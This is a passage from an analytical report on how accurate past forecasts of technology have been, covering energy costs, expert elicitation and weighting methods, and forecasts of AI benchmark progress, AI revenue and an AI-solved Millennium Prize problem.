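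The models' forecasts are pessimistic partly because of how they use Wright's law. Under this law, each solar panel bought today makes later panels cheaper, so a model that optimises with full knowledge of the future will add panels implausibly fast. Modellers prevent this by limiting how fast a technology can grow, or by setting a floor cost below which it can never fall.

Once a modelled cost reaches its floor, the learning rate no longer affects it. Suppose a system costs $1,000, the learning rate is 20% and the modeller sets a floor of $500. The cost reaches the floor after about three doublings of cumulative production. After eight doublings, Wright's law alone would give $168, but the model still uses $500. Way and colleagues found that actual solar costs had repeatedly fallen below the floors that modellers set between 1997 and 2020.

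Cost floors and growth limits can only raise the projected cost, so they produce errors in one direction even if the learning rate is right. Both are still specialists' judgments. A modeller who sets a minimum cost for solar power is making much the same guess as an interviewed expert, but without giving a probability.

Way and colleagues found that the International Energy Agency's projections of solar electricity costs were also consistently too high. A forecast made with Wright's law in 2010 came much closer to the actual cost in 2020. Projections by agencies and models were more accurate for mature technologies such as fossil fuels, whose inflation-adjusted prices have no clear long-run trend.

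### Scenarios under fixed policy

Agencies often reply that their projections are not forecasts. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes an *Annual Energy Outlook* whose main scenario assumes that current laws stay unchanged, so tax credits with an end date expire on schedule. Congress extended the credits for wind and solar power several times, and EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) gives this as one reason why both technologies grew faster than projected.

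That is a fair defence of the agency's growth figures, because a scenario that assumes a subsidy will expire leaves out the wind farms that its renewal paid for. But EIA also lists rapidly falling technology costs among the causes, and an American tax credit accounts for only part of the worldwide fall in solar panel prices.

Way and colleagues plotted cost projections from climate-economy models and the International Energy Agency, choosing the scenarios with the strongest climate policies and the fastest technical progress. The projected costs were still too high, even though governments adopted weaker policies than those scenarios assumed, so weak policy assumptions do not explain the errors.

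Forecasts of US oil and gas production also contain large errors that climate policy cannot explain. From about 2008, drillers learned to extract gas from shale much more cheaply, using longer horizontal wells and better hydraulic fracturing. Gas production rose faster than in nearly all of EIA's scenarios, and in some years it exceeded even the one that assumed larger resources and faster technical progress. Oil production followed a few years later. Forecasters can therefore underestimate fossil-fuel technologies just as they can renewable ones.

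EIA also overestimated coal use and total energy consumption, which stayed roughly flat after the mid-2000s. All these errors are consistent with forecasters expecting the energy system to change less than it did. Nuclear output stayed close to the projections, but it came almost entirely from existing reactors, so it doesn't test forecasts of new reactors' costs. Electricity prices were also close, but partly because cheaper fuel and renewable power offset higher capital and regulatory costs, so the accurate price projections don't show that EIA forecast each of these components correctly.

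### Inventions, weapons and medicine

Researchers have also checked long-range forecasts outside energy. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) assessed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, had called "very likely" in 1967. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) checked about 300 forecasts for the US Department of Defense. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assessed 81 forecasts of what armies would have by 2020. It also describes a 1981 Delphi study of mental health care, which Parente and Anderson-Parente checked 30 years later.

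| Forecasts | Who judged them | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations | Eight specialists from industry and universities | A panel rating of at least "okay" for having happened by 2000 | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues, up to 10 years ahead | The study's analysts | The event happened close to the predicted date | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues, 11 years or more ahead | The study's analysts | The event happened close to the predicted date | 14% |
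| Military technology in 2020 | Ten senior US Army scientists | A proven system existed anywhere in the world | 76% average score |
| Mental health Delphi, 1981 to 2011 | Parente and Anderson-Parente | The predicted outcome was correct | 72% (13 of 18) |

Much of the gap between 14% and 76% comes from the scoring rules. Fye and colleagues allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's length in either direction. A technology predicted in 2000 for 2020 had to appear between 2014 and 2026, so one that arrived in 2012 counted as a failure. Kott and Perconti would have counted it as a success, because they accepted any system that had passed its final tests, was on sale or was in trial use by 2020. They also gave partial credit for partly correct forecasts.

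Kott and Perconti drew on a novel and a magazine article as well as formal reports. They rewrote cautious statements that a technology might appear as statements that it would, which made the forecasts easier to prove wrong. Other choices made the forecasts look better. The judges worked in 2018 and had to anticipate the last two years of the forecast period, and the list contained opposite predictions, which guaranteed that at least one would be right. For example, one forecaster expected electromagnetic guns on aircraft and another expected none.

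The Delphi panel had predicted that 9 developments would occur and 9 would not. Someone tossing a coin for each would get at least 13 right about one time in twenty, so the panel probably knew something. But the score doesn't show how hard the questions were, and well-informed guesses might have scored just as well.

### Why computing forecasts did best

All three technology studies found that forecasts about computing or information were the most accurate. Albright's judges rated about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication as correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) reports that the best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives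 for mining.

Among the military forecasts, those about sensing, communication and other uses of information scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than other forecasts, but couldn't explain why from their data.

Albright suggests that computing was easier to forecast because its falling costs and rising performance were already visible in 1967, and then continued. This supports extrapolating trends with long records, but other trends also looked firm in the 1960s, and a forecaster had to know which would last. The economist John Kay argues that anyone who had extended the earlier pace of progress in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened, and that electronics was the only area where they would have expected too little (Kay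 (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*).

Another explanation gives the forecasters less credit: computing may have advanced faster than other fields, so almost any optimistic prediction about it would have come true eventually. The most optimistic wind experts scored well after 2015 for the same reason.

### Experts, trends and timing

Fye and colleagues tested nine features of a forecast and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods produced the most accurate forecasts. Methods that consulted experts produced the most forecasts of events that had happened, whether or not on time. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will occur, while quantitative methods are best at predicting when.

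*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a follow-up commissioned by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, checked 435 forecasts of ten years or more. They covered population, the economy, the environment and other subjects as well as technology. Forecasts based on trends were again more accurate than those based on expert opinion. Accuracy did not differ detectably between forecasts of 10 years, 11–20 years and more than 20 years. Forecasts about the economy were the least accurate.

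This result may not be further support for trend extrapolation over experts, because the two groups did not answer the same questions. Population can be forecast fairly well from people already alive, while a new invention may have no past data. If forecasters used trends for the easier questions, trends would score better even if experts were equally skilled. The comparison of both methods on the same six energy technologies is small but more informative on this point. The follow-up also isn't fully independent of Albright's study, because Kahn and Wiener's book was one of its sources.

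Mullins and Fye and colleagues found that events came earlier than predicted about as often as later, whereas forecasts for solar panels and batteries erred in one direction. But timing errors can be measured only for events that have happened. The even split therefore leaves out predicted inventions that never appeared, and understates how often forecasters were too optimistic.

A list of expected inventions is scored only on whether the listed inventions appear, so forecasters aren't penalized for missing important ones they never thought of. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they didn't count these omissions.

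Omissions can be common in medical forecasts. *Past speculations of the future* (Doos, Packer and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 15 sets of forecasts of health technology, 13 of which relied on experts, and found only two earlier studies that had checked the accuracy of such forecasts. In one of them, cancer specialists were good at identifying drugs that would have little impact over five years, but missed 37% of those that turned out to need official guidance.

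### Forecasts with probabilities

Few long-range forecasters state how confident they are. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates behind their list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean they expected at least 90 of the 100 innovations to appear, which would make them severely overconfident. They may have meant only that 90% of the innovations had a good chance of appearing, in which case they were overconfident, but less so.

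A medical panel that met in 2001 estimated how likely various treatments and tests for Alzheimer's disease and heart disease were to be in widespread use within 20 years. In 2017 and 2018, new panels, which included some of the original members, judged 15 of the 17 forecasts to be close to correct or at least in the right direction (Shekelle and Goldman (2018), in *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*). They also identified three important innovations that the first panel had missed, including the replacement of heart valves through a catheter.

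The judging was lenient, because a low-probability forecast counted as close to correct if the innovation hadn't happened but researchers were still working on it. The stated probabilities allow a stricter test. The 2001 panel gave each of the five Alzheimer's innovations a 30% or 40% chance, which implies that about two should have arrived, but the judges thought none would by 2021. If the five were independent, a well-calibrated panel would see that result about one time in nine, so it is only weak evidence of optimism. The heart panel's worst forecast is clearer evidence, because it gave a 100% chance that magnetic resonance imaging would replace the standard way of examining heart arteries, which didn't happen.

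### Events and costs

Most of these retrospective studies score whether an event happened, and sometimes when, rather than cost trends. Some of the forecasts that Mullins checked give quantities, such as a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000, but many are much vaguer. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, cites a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, and asks how accurate a weather forecast has to be to count as reliable. *Delphi method applicability in drug foresight* describes a similar difficulty with a 2009–2011 study, in which some predictions included a suggested cause as well as the change itself.

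The 2007 solar elicitation's score depends on the scoring rule. All 18 specialists thought panels would probably cost $1.20 per watt or less by 2030. Kott and Perconti's rule would count this as a complete success, because prices were below that level by early 2012. If 2030 is treated as the predicted date, Fye and colleagues' rule would count it as a failure, because prices had to reach that level between 2023 and 2037. Neither rule measures the size of the error in the price forecast.

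## What the choice of experts and questions does to the forecasts

An organiser who recruits reactor vendors instead of professors, or interviews experts instead of sending them an online survey, will get different forecasts. Several groups have measured these differences by pooling old elicitations or running experiments. Most could only compare the forecasts with each other, because they were for 2030 and the actual values were not yet known. These comparisons can show that a choice changes the forecasts, but not which choice makes them more accurate.

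### Employers and countries

For nuclear power, Anadón and colleagues pooled 393 median forecasts of reactor costs in 2030. They used regression to separate the effects of an expert's employer and country from those of reactor type and research budget. Industry experts forecast costs about 37% higher than academics did, and experts in public institutions about 15% higher. American experts' medians were about 20% below those of European experts. These figures are converted from logarithmic regression coefficients, which would give about 32%, 14% and 22% if read directly as percentages.

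European and private-sector experts were more optimistic about solar power, but the evidence is weaker. Anadon and colleagues found that the 10th percentiles of Europeans' cost estimates were about a fifth lower than Americans', but the difference in medians was mostly not statistically significant. Private-sector experts gave lower medians than public-sector experts in the main sample, but higher ones when the researchers dropped the one-third of estimates that had no research budget in dollars.

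Differences in the questions may also explain the European result. All the European solar experts took part in the Milan study, which asked directly for a levelized cost, whereas the American studies asked about components. Thinking about each component separately may make experts more cautious.

Both research teams suggest that one cause of the differences is availability, the tendency to judge by what comes to mind most easily. European nuclear experts had recently watched projects run over budget, whereas American experts had seen little construction. People in the nuclear industry also deal with licensing and labour costs that academics rarely encounter. In solar power, European experts had lived through a subsidised boom, and company employees saw prices fall in the course of their work.

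Vivid examples cause availability bias when they crowd out other evidence, but they can also be good evidence, as when an expert learns about reactor costs from a recent project that ran over budget. Judged by Western costs, forecasts from the groups closest to recent projects differed from the others in the right direction for both technologies, but not by nearly enough. Raising the 2010 nuclear survey's midpoint of $4,240 per kilowatt by 37% gives only $5,800, compared with Vogtle's actual cost of $8,500.

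Recent experience is a poor guide when conditions change. In the wind surveys, turbine manufacturers at first expected the smallest fall in offshore costs. They later expected a larger fall than developers did, and shortly afterwards Western manufacturers raised their prices.

Choosing the most knowledgeable people doesn't remove the problem. Doos and colleagues cite an analysis of German and Austrian Delphi studies from the 1990s, in which the experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable were more optimistic than those who rated themselves somewhat lower. Optimism would have made forecasts more accurate for solar panels but less accurate for Western reactors. An organiser can't know in advance whether the more optimistic groups will be more accurate, which is a good reason to recruit a mixed panel.

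### Interviews and online surveys

In the largest comparison of formats, *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts’ confidence*, Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini pooled 16 elicitations with 169 experts on nuclear power, solar power, biofuels, electricity from biomass, and carbon capture. They measured confidence by the width of each expert's 10th–90th percentile range relative to the median.

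Experts who answered in person gave ranges 33% wider than those who answered online or by post. Their ranges were wider because their 10th percentiles were lower, while their 90th percentiles were no higher. Nemet and colleagues infer that interviewers get experts to consider more technical possibilities, but not more obstacles.

They treat the wider ranges as a reduction in overconfidence. That is plausible on average, since *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* found that experts' ranges missed the realized costs more often than statistical models' ranges did. But a wider range helps only if it widens on the side where the outcome falls.

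Suppose an expert in an online survey gives a median of $100 and a 10th–90th percentile range of $70 to $130. If the range were a third wider and only the bottom moved, it would be $50 to $130. The interval score is a standard measure of such forecasts, and lower is better. For a 10th–90th percentile range, it equals the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the actual value falls outside it.

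| Actual cost | Score for $70–130 | Score for $50–130 |
|---|---|---|
| $55 | 210 | 80 |
| $100 | 60 | 80 |
| $200 | 760 | 780 |

The wider range is much better if the cost falls to $55, as the cost of a solar panel might have, and slightly worse in the other two cases. An interview that lowers only the bottom of the range doesn't help with a technology like the American reactors, which cost twice as much as forecast.

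The effect of interviews on the width of experts' ranges is also less certain than the pooled figure suggests. In their earlier nuclear study, the same three researchers found narrower ranges in interviews, but interviews supplied only 3% of the estimates. The solar study found no consistent effect on width, but experts interviewed in person gave medians 50–70% lower than those questioned online, and so closer to what happened.

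None of these comparisons randomly assigned experts to a format. Different teams ran the interviews and the online surveys and asked different questions, and experts willing to sit through a long interview may have had broader views to begin with. Bistline (2013), in *Energy Technology Expert Elicitations*, also suggests that face-to-face interviews may limit overconfidence, especially about extreme outcomes. The experts in that study expected gas turbine efficiency to improve more slowly than in the past.

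Other differences in confidence were smaller. Academics' ranges were about 12% wider than those of private-sector experts, and Europeans' were about 12% narrower than Americans', mainly because of biofuels. Adjusting for such differences can change a conclusion. Nuclear experts gave narrower ranges than solar experts on a simple average, but 17% wider ones after adjustment.

The research budget that organisers specify also affects the forecasts. Nemet and colleagues found that larger budgets lowered experts' best-case costs but had no overall effect on the width of their ranges, which shows how uncertain they were. The ranges widened for solar power, perhaps because more money would pay for riskier designs. They narrowed for biofuels, where experts may have had a few specific bottlenecks in mind.

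### Why ranges are too narrow

People tend to draw firm conclusions from a few cases. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements*, a book chapter, describes a 1971 survey in which Tversky and Kahneman found that even mathematical psychologists treated small samples as highly representative. An energy specialist may know only a handful of factories or plants well. If those few happen to have similar costs, the specialist will underestimate how much costs can vary.

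Anchoring also narrows ranges. Asking for the extremes before the median is meant to prevent this, but today's cost is still an obvious anchor. Anadon and colleagues suggest that solar experts generally took current costs as the worst case for 2030, which would explain why an expert's background had no detectable effect on the 90th percentile of the cost forecasts.

Anchoring can also shift the median. People who extend a long trend by judgment tend to flatten it, so their forecasts of a falling cost tend to be too high. This would help explain the errors on solar panels and batteries, but not the forecasts for Western reactors, which were too low.

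Warning experts about overconfidence helps only to a limited extent. The Harvard nuclear survey included a lesson on overconfidence, with a well-known chart showing how badly physicists had judged the uncertainty of their measurements of the speed of light. Its experts also gave the extreme values first and took six steps to review their ranges. Seventeen experts from the Harvard and Milan nuclear surveys later met to discuss their reasoning, and only a few changed their estimates, each slightly.

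In a pilot experiment published in 2021, forecasters who were briefed on policy, economic and social factors that could shape a technology's future gave wider ranges than forecasters who received no help. The researchers propose going back and forth between technical specialists and people who know about policy and technology adoption. This fits the record on solar panels, where the specialists judged efficiency well but missed the growth of the market. However, the reported result concerns only the width of the ranges, and a briefing that made forecasters vaguely uneasy could have widened them just as much.

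The evidence for rewording the question is stronger. In 2010, Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues reported three studies in which 79 specialists in public health and ecology predicted disease rates and the size of marine populations. The specialists gave a lowest value, a highest value and a best guess, then said how confident they were that their range contained the true value. After the researchers rescaled each range to 80% confidence, the ranges contained the true value 68% of the time. That is still overconfident, but in two of the studies the method did better than asking for an 80% range directly. One reason may be that people are better at judging how good a range is than at producing one for a set confidence level. Nobody has shown that the method also improves forecasts of costs 15 years ahead.

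### Weighting experts by past performance

An organiser can also test each expert and give more weight to those who do well. According to Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, some experts' 90% ranges contain the true value less than 10% of the time, while other experts' ranges are reliable.

Roger Cooke's method tests experts on questions, often about ten, from their own field. The organiser knows the answers but the experts don't. For each question, the expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile, which divide the possible values into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true values should fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest.

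The first score measures calibration. If s_i is the share of true values that fell in bin i, p_i the share that should have, and N the number of questions, the method calculates

2N × [sum of s_i ln(s_i / p_i)].

This is zero for a perfect match and grows as the shares diverge. The calibration score is the probability, calculated from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

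The second score, information, measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are relative to a flat distribution over a range wide enough to include every expert's answers. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores.

In the example below, two experts answer ten questions about costs. For simplicity, each expert's percentiles cover the same range on a scale from 0 to 100 for every question.

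| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True values in the four bins, lowest first | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 4, 4, 2, 0 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.006 |
| 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | 20, 50, 80 | 45, 50, 55 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.76 |
| Product of the scores | 0.15 | 0.011 |
| Weight | 94% | 6% |

Expert B is almost eight times as informative as A, but four of the ten costs were below B's 5th percentile, so A gets nearly all the weight. Calibration scores vary by factors of hundreds and information scores usually by much less, so experts can't get the most weight just by giving narrow ranges. Analysts can also set a minimum calibration score, and a minimum of 0.05 would exclude B.

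Early tests of the method often scored the weighted forecasts on the same questions that had set the weights, which favours weighting. A fair test sets the weights on some questions and scores the result on others. In 2008, the decision analyst Robert Clemen did this for 14 studies, and performance weights did better than equal weights in nine. If the two were equally good, a result at least that favourable would occur about one time in five. Abigail Colson and Cooke ran a larger test in 2017, and performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen by chance less than one time in a thousand.

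The larger test is fairly strong evidence for the method, at least on questions like those used to set the weights. Critics such as Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argue that existing studies can't settle the matter and that controlled experiments are needed. The weight can also fall on only one or two experts, which discards much of the variety in the panel's views.

None of the energy-cost elicitations described so far weighted their experts this way. Cooke's method has been used for longer in nuclear safety, where the European Commission and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sponsored elicitations in the 1990s on the consequences of reactor accidents.

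The method would be hard to apply to cost forecasts. An organiser can easily ask about last year's panel prices, but an expert who follows prices closely may have no special ability to forecast them 15 years ahead. Questions about the outcomes of older long-range forecasts would be more relevant, but someone who has worked in the field since then already knows the answers.

The calibration score also treats the questions as independent. If Expert B's ten questions had all been about renewable energy in the 2010s, one unexpected increase in subsidies could have caused all four misses, and the same score would be much weaker evidence that B is poorly calibrated.

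### Rating a technology's design

In a 2024 study of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, Katrin Sievert, Tobias Schmidt and Bjarne Steffen of ETH Zurich asked experts how complex each component's design was and how much builders would have to customise it, instead of asking for costs. They then used a classification that Abhishek Malhotra and Schmidt had published in 2020 to match each component's ratings to a range of learning rates from the record of other technologies.

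The last step is to add up the costs of the components. According to Renewable Carbon's *Cost of direct air carbon capture to remain higher than hoped*, the machines include mature parts, such as compressors, that manufacturers can't make much cheaper. The researchers also added the costs of fitting the parts together, supplying energy and running the machines.

Suppose a plant costs $1,000, half of it for a new component with a 20% learning rate and half for compressors. After five doublings in production of the new component, its cost falls from $500 to $164. The world already makes so many compressors that these plants barely add to the total, so the compressors still cost $500 and the whole plant costs $664. Applying the 20% rate to the whole plant, instead of treating the two parts separately, would give $328.

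The team checked the method against past costs of solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to produce heat. According to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, which Schmidt and Steffen also co-wrote, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. Unlike most of the regressions, this check measures accuracy, but it is a mild test because wide ranges overlap with actual costs more easily than narrow ones. The classification also dates from 2020, when everyone in the field knew that solar panels had become cheap. An expert rating solar panels in 2007 might have given the same answers, since the panels were already standardised, but the check can't establish that.

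The 2026 geothermal study applied the ratings to a technology whose future is still uncertain. Existing geothermal plants are hydrothermal, meaning they draw on natural underground hot water. The study estimated a learning rate of -20% from the costs of 206 plants, which means costs rose 20% with each doubling of capacity. Developers had used the best sites first, and drilling crews could apply little of what they learned in one place to the rock elsewhere. The 90% interval runs from -41% to -3%, and correcting for exchange rates moves the estimate to -14%.

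Two new designs might do better. Enhanced systems fracture the rock to let water through, and closed-loop systems circulate fluid through sealed wells. Eleven experts rated all three kinds, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 1 to 3, where a higher number means slower expected learning.

| | Complexity | Need for customization |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrothermal | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Enhanced | 2.5 | 2.4 |
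| Closed-loop | 2.4 | 2.2 |

The new designs depend less on finding suitable rock but are more complicated to build. The researchers conclude that neither is likely to become cheaper worldwide as quickly as solar panels did. They used the ratings only to compare the designs with hydrothermal plants, not to calculate a learning rate for each. There were also too few raters for differences of 0.2 to mean much.

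Ratings may also reflect an industry's habits as much as the technology. According to the geothermal study, construction costs stayed stable or fell when France and South Korea built series of standardised reactors, but rose in the United States, where utilities customised theirs. An expert asked how much customisation a reactor needs could reasonably have given a different answer in each country. Geothermal learning rates also vary by country, at +18% in the United States and -53% in New Zealand.

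The two ways of using experts now lead to different conclusions about geothermal power. The International Energy Agency's 2024 geothermal report drew on a conventional elicitation to project that costs could fall by up to 80% by 2035, but the ratings study casts doubt on a fall that large. At the American learning rate of 18%, an 80% fall would take about eight doublings of capacity, or nearly a 280-fold increase. Hydrothermal capacity cannot grow that much by 2035, but the capacity of enhanced systems conceivably could, because they are starting from a handful of plants. The 18% rate is also uncertain, because the cost data give only 70% confidence that the American rate is above zero.

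## How forecasts of AI progress have scored

Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Later forecasts have been closer on many standard tests of AI, although forecasters have continued to underestimate its progress in mathematics and its revenue. Several well-known predictions about AI and jobs were too high.

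### The 2022 tournament

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, generalists with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. They worked through four stages over four months and stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022. The organisers encouraged them to be accurate and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts. In most of the energy elicitations, experts were questioned separately.

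By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities participants assigned to four AI results that later occurred. Three were scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems for school students), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

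| Result that occurred | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A good forecast can still give a low probability to what happens. Suppose the figures are the probabilities that participants gave to results at least as good as the actual ones. If the four results were independent, all four would land in the top fifth of a well-calibrated forecast about one time in 600. But better language models improved all four at once, and if the results were perfectly correlated, this would happen one time in five. The superforecasters were probably too pessimistic about AI, but their four misses are closer to one large miss than to four independent ones.

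The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50 (logarithmic errors of -0.51 and -0.76). Whole electrolyser projects cost about twice what experts had forecast, which helps to explain why the hydrogen forecasts were too low. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, so the median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes were too high by factors of 32 and 60.

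The same people were too pessimistic about AI and too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture, so a general habit of optimism or pessimism about technology can't explain these errors. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about all of these technologies, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on the other two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Participants' accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on the risk of human extinction.

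### What the simple rules mean for AI

The organisers also compared participants with two simple rules, one that forecast no change and one that continued the current trend. Individual participants did not beat either. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Weak evidence suggests that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the rules' success partly to questions about unlikely events that didn't happen and about quantities that change slowly.

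Neither reason applies to the four AI results. A no-change rule would have got all of them wrong, so its good overall score must come from other questions.

The trend rule would have done better than most participants on MATH. The best score was about 7% when researchers published the test in March 2021 and about 50% by June 2022. A straight line through those two points reaches 100% before the end of 2023, which is too fast but closer to what happened than most participants' forecasts were. However, two points are weak evidence of a trend, and a careful forecaster might have treated the jump between them as a one-off. The Olympiad had no series of AI scores to extend in 2022. The tournament therefore gives little direct evidence on whether AI progress is better forecast by people or by extending trends.

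Other forecasts from before 2025 mostly erred in the same direction. In contests run by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt between 2021 and 2023, both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated scores on tests such as MATH. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that by the second year the AI researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that participants in a Metaculus forecasting tournament with prize money also underestimated benchmark progress. The exception is a 2016 survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Looking back on their answers, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judges them "just right" at first sight.

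### The survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked the public to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. The 421 respondents came mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. In an analysis written with the survey's organisers, the research group Epoch AI describes the respondents as mostly junior people who expected rapid progress. About 73% reported some experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

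The last column of the table divides the gain they forecast by the gain that occurred.

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Forecast gain as a share of actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
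| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |

The median forecast was close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench. Epoch AI suggests two reasons for the Cybench error, based on the few dozen written explanations. Some respondents thought the test was hard and did not extend the past trend in scores. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because they would attract scrutiny.

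The accuracy on FrontierMath was partly luck. During the forecasting period, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% too low and the median made afterwards was about 10% too high, so pooling them nearly cancelled the errors. The RE-Bench result is also incomplete, because it covers five of the benchmark's seven tasks and leaves out two leading models that might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so its first and last scores are not strictly comparable.

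Some respondents also gave 80% (10th–90th percentile) ranges. The share of ranges that contained the result was between 70% and 87% for each of the five benchmarks, and averaged 81%. These ranges look much better calibrated than the energy experts' ranges. But there were only five outcomes, each with ranges from more than a hundred people, so one more surprise like Cybench would have made many of them miss together. The forecasts also looked only one year ahead, a far shorter period than most energy elicitations covered.

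Respondents did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of respondents' 80% ranges contained it. The survey gave them a partly outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. A correct starting figure would still have left many forecasts too low, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

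Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models posed. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. These forecasts have a Brier score (the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome) of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three related questions are too few to judge forecasting skill, but the results give no sign that respondents' skill with benchmarks carried over to risk ratings.

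### Solving a Millennium Prize problem

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. In August and September 2025, the institute asked them how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for each, and mathematicians had solved one by then. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a median forecast among 277 experts of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

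OpenAI solved a Millennium Prize problem a year later. On 8 September 2026, it announced that about 10,000 AI agents had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the proof has been checked in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics. If the experts' 10% is spread evenly over the months to the end of 2027, it implies about a 4.5% chance of a solution within a year.

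The experts' near-term figures are close to what one would predict from the record of human mathematicians. They have produced one solution in 25 years, a rate of 4% a year, which implies a 9% chance of another by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. Many of the experts who gave low forecasts cited this record. The median expert therefore seems to have expected AI to have little effect until the 2030s.

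A quarter of the experts gave at least 20% for 2027, and another quarter gave 3% or less. Those who gave high forecasts often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians might be 12 to 18 months from solving one of the problems, which turned out to be Navier–Stokes. A different company solved it at nearly the time he predicted.

The formal score may differ from this verdict because the prize rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and the award. Many experts who gave low forecasts said that this delay nearly ruled out 2027 and 2030. If the question depends on an award, the OpenAI proof cannot count before September 2028, and a low forecast for 2027 will prove correct. Its accuracy would then be due to the Clay Institute's procedures and would provide little evidence about how well experts forecast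 AI progress.

The panel was still more optimistic than an earlier group. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences answered a survey that asked when AI would solve an unsolved problem of this kind. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives their median answer as about 2054, which was about 28 years too late.

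### Time horizons

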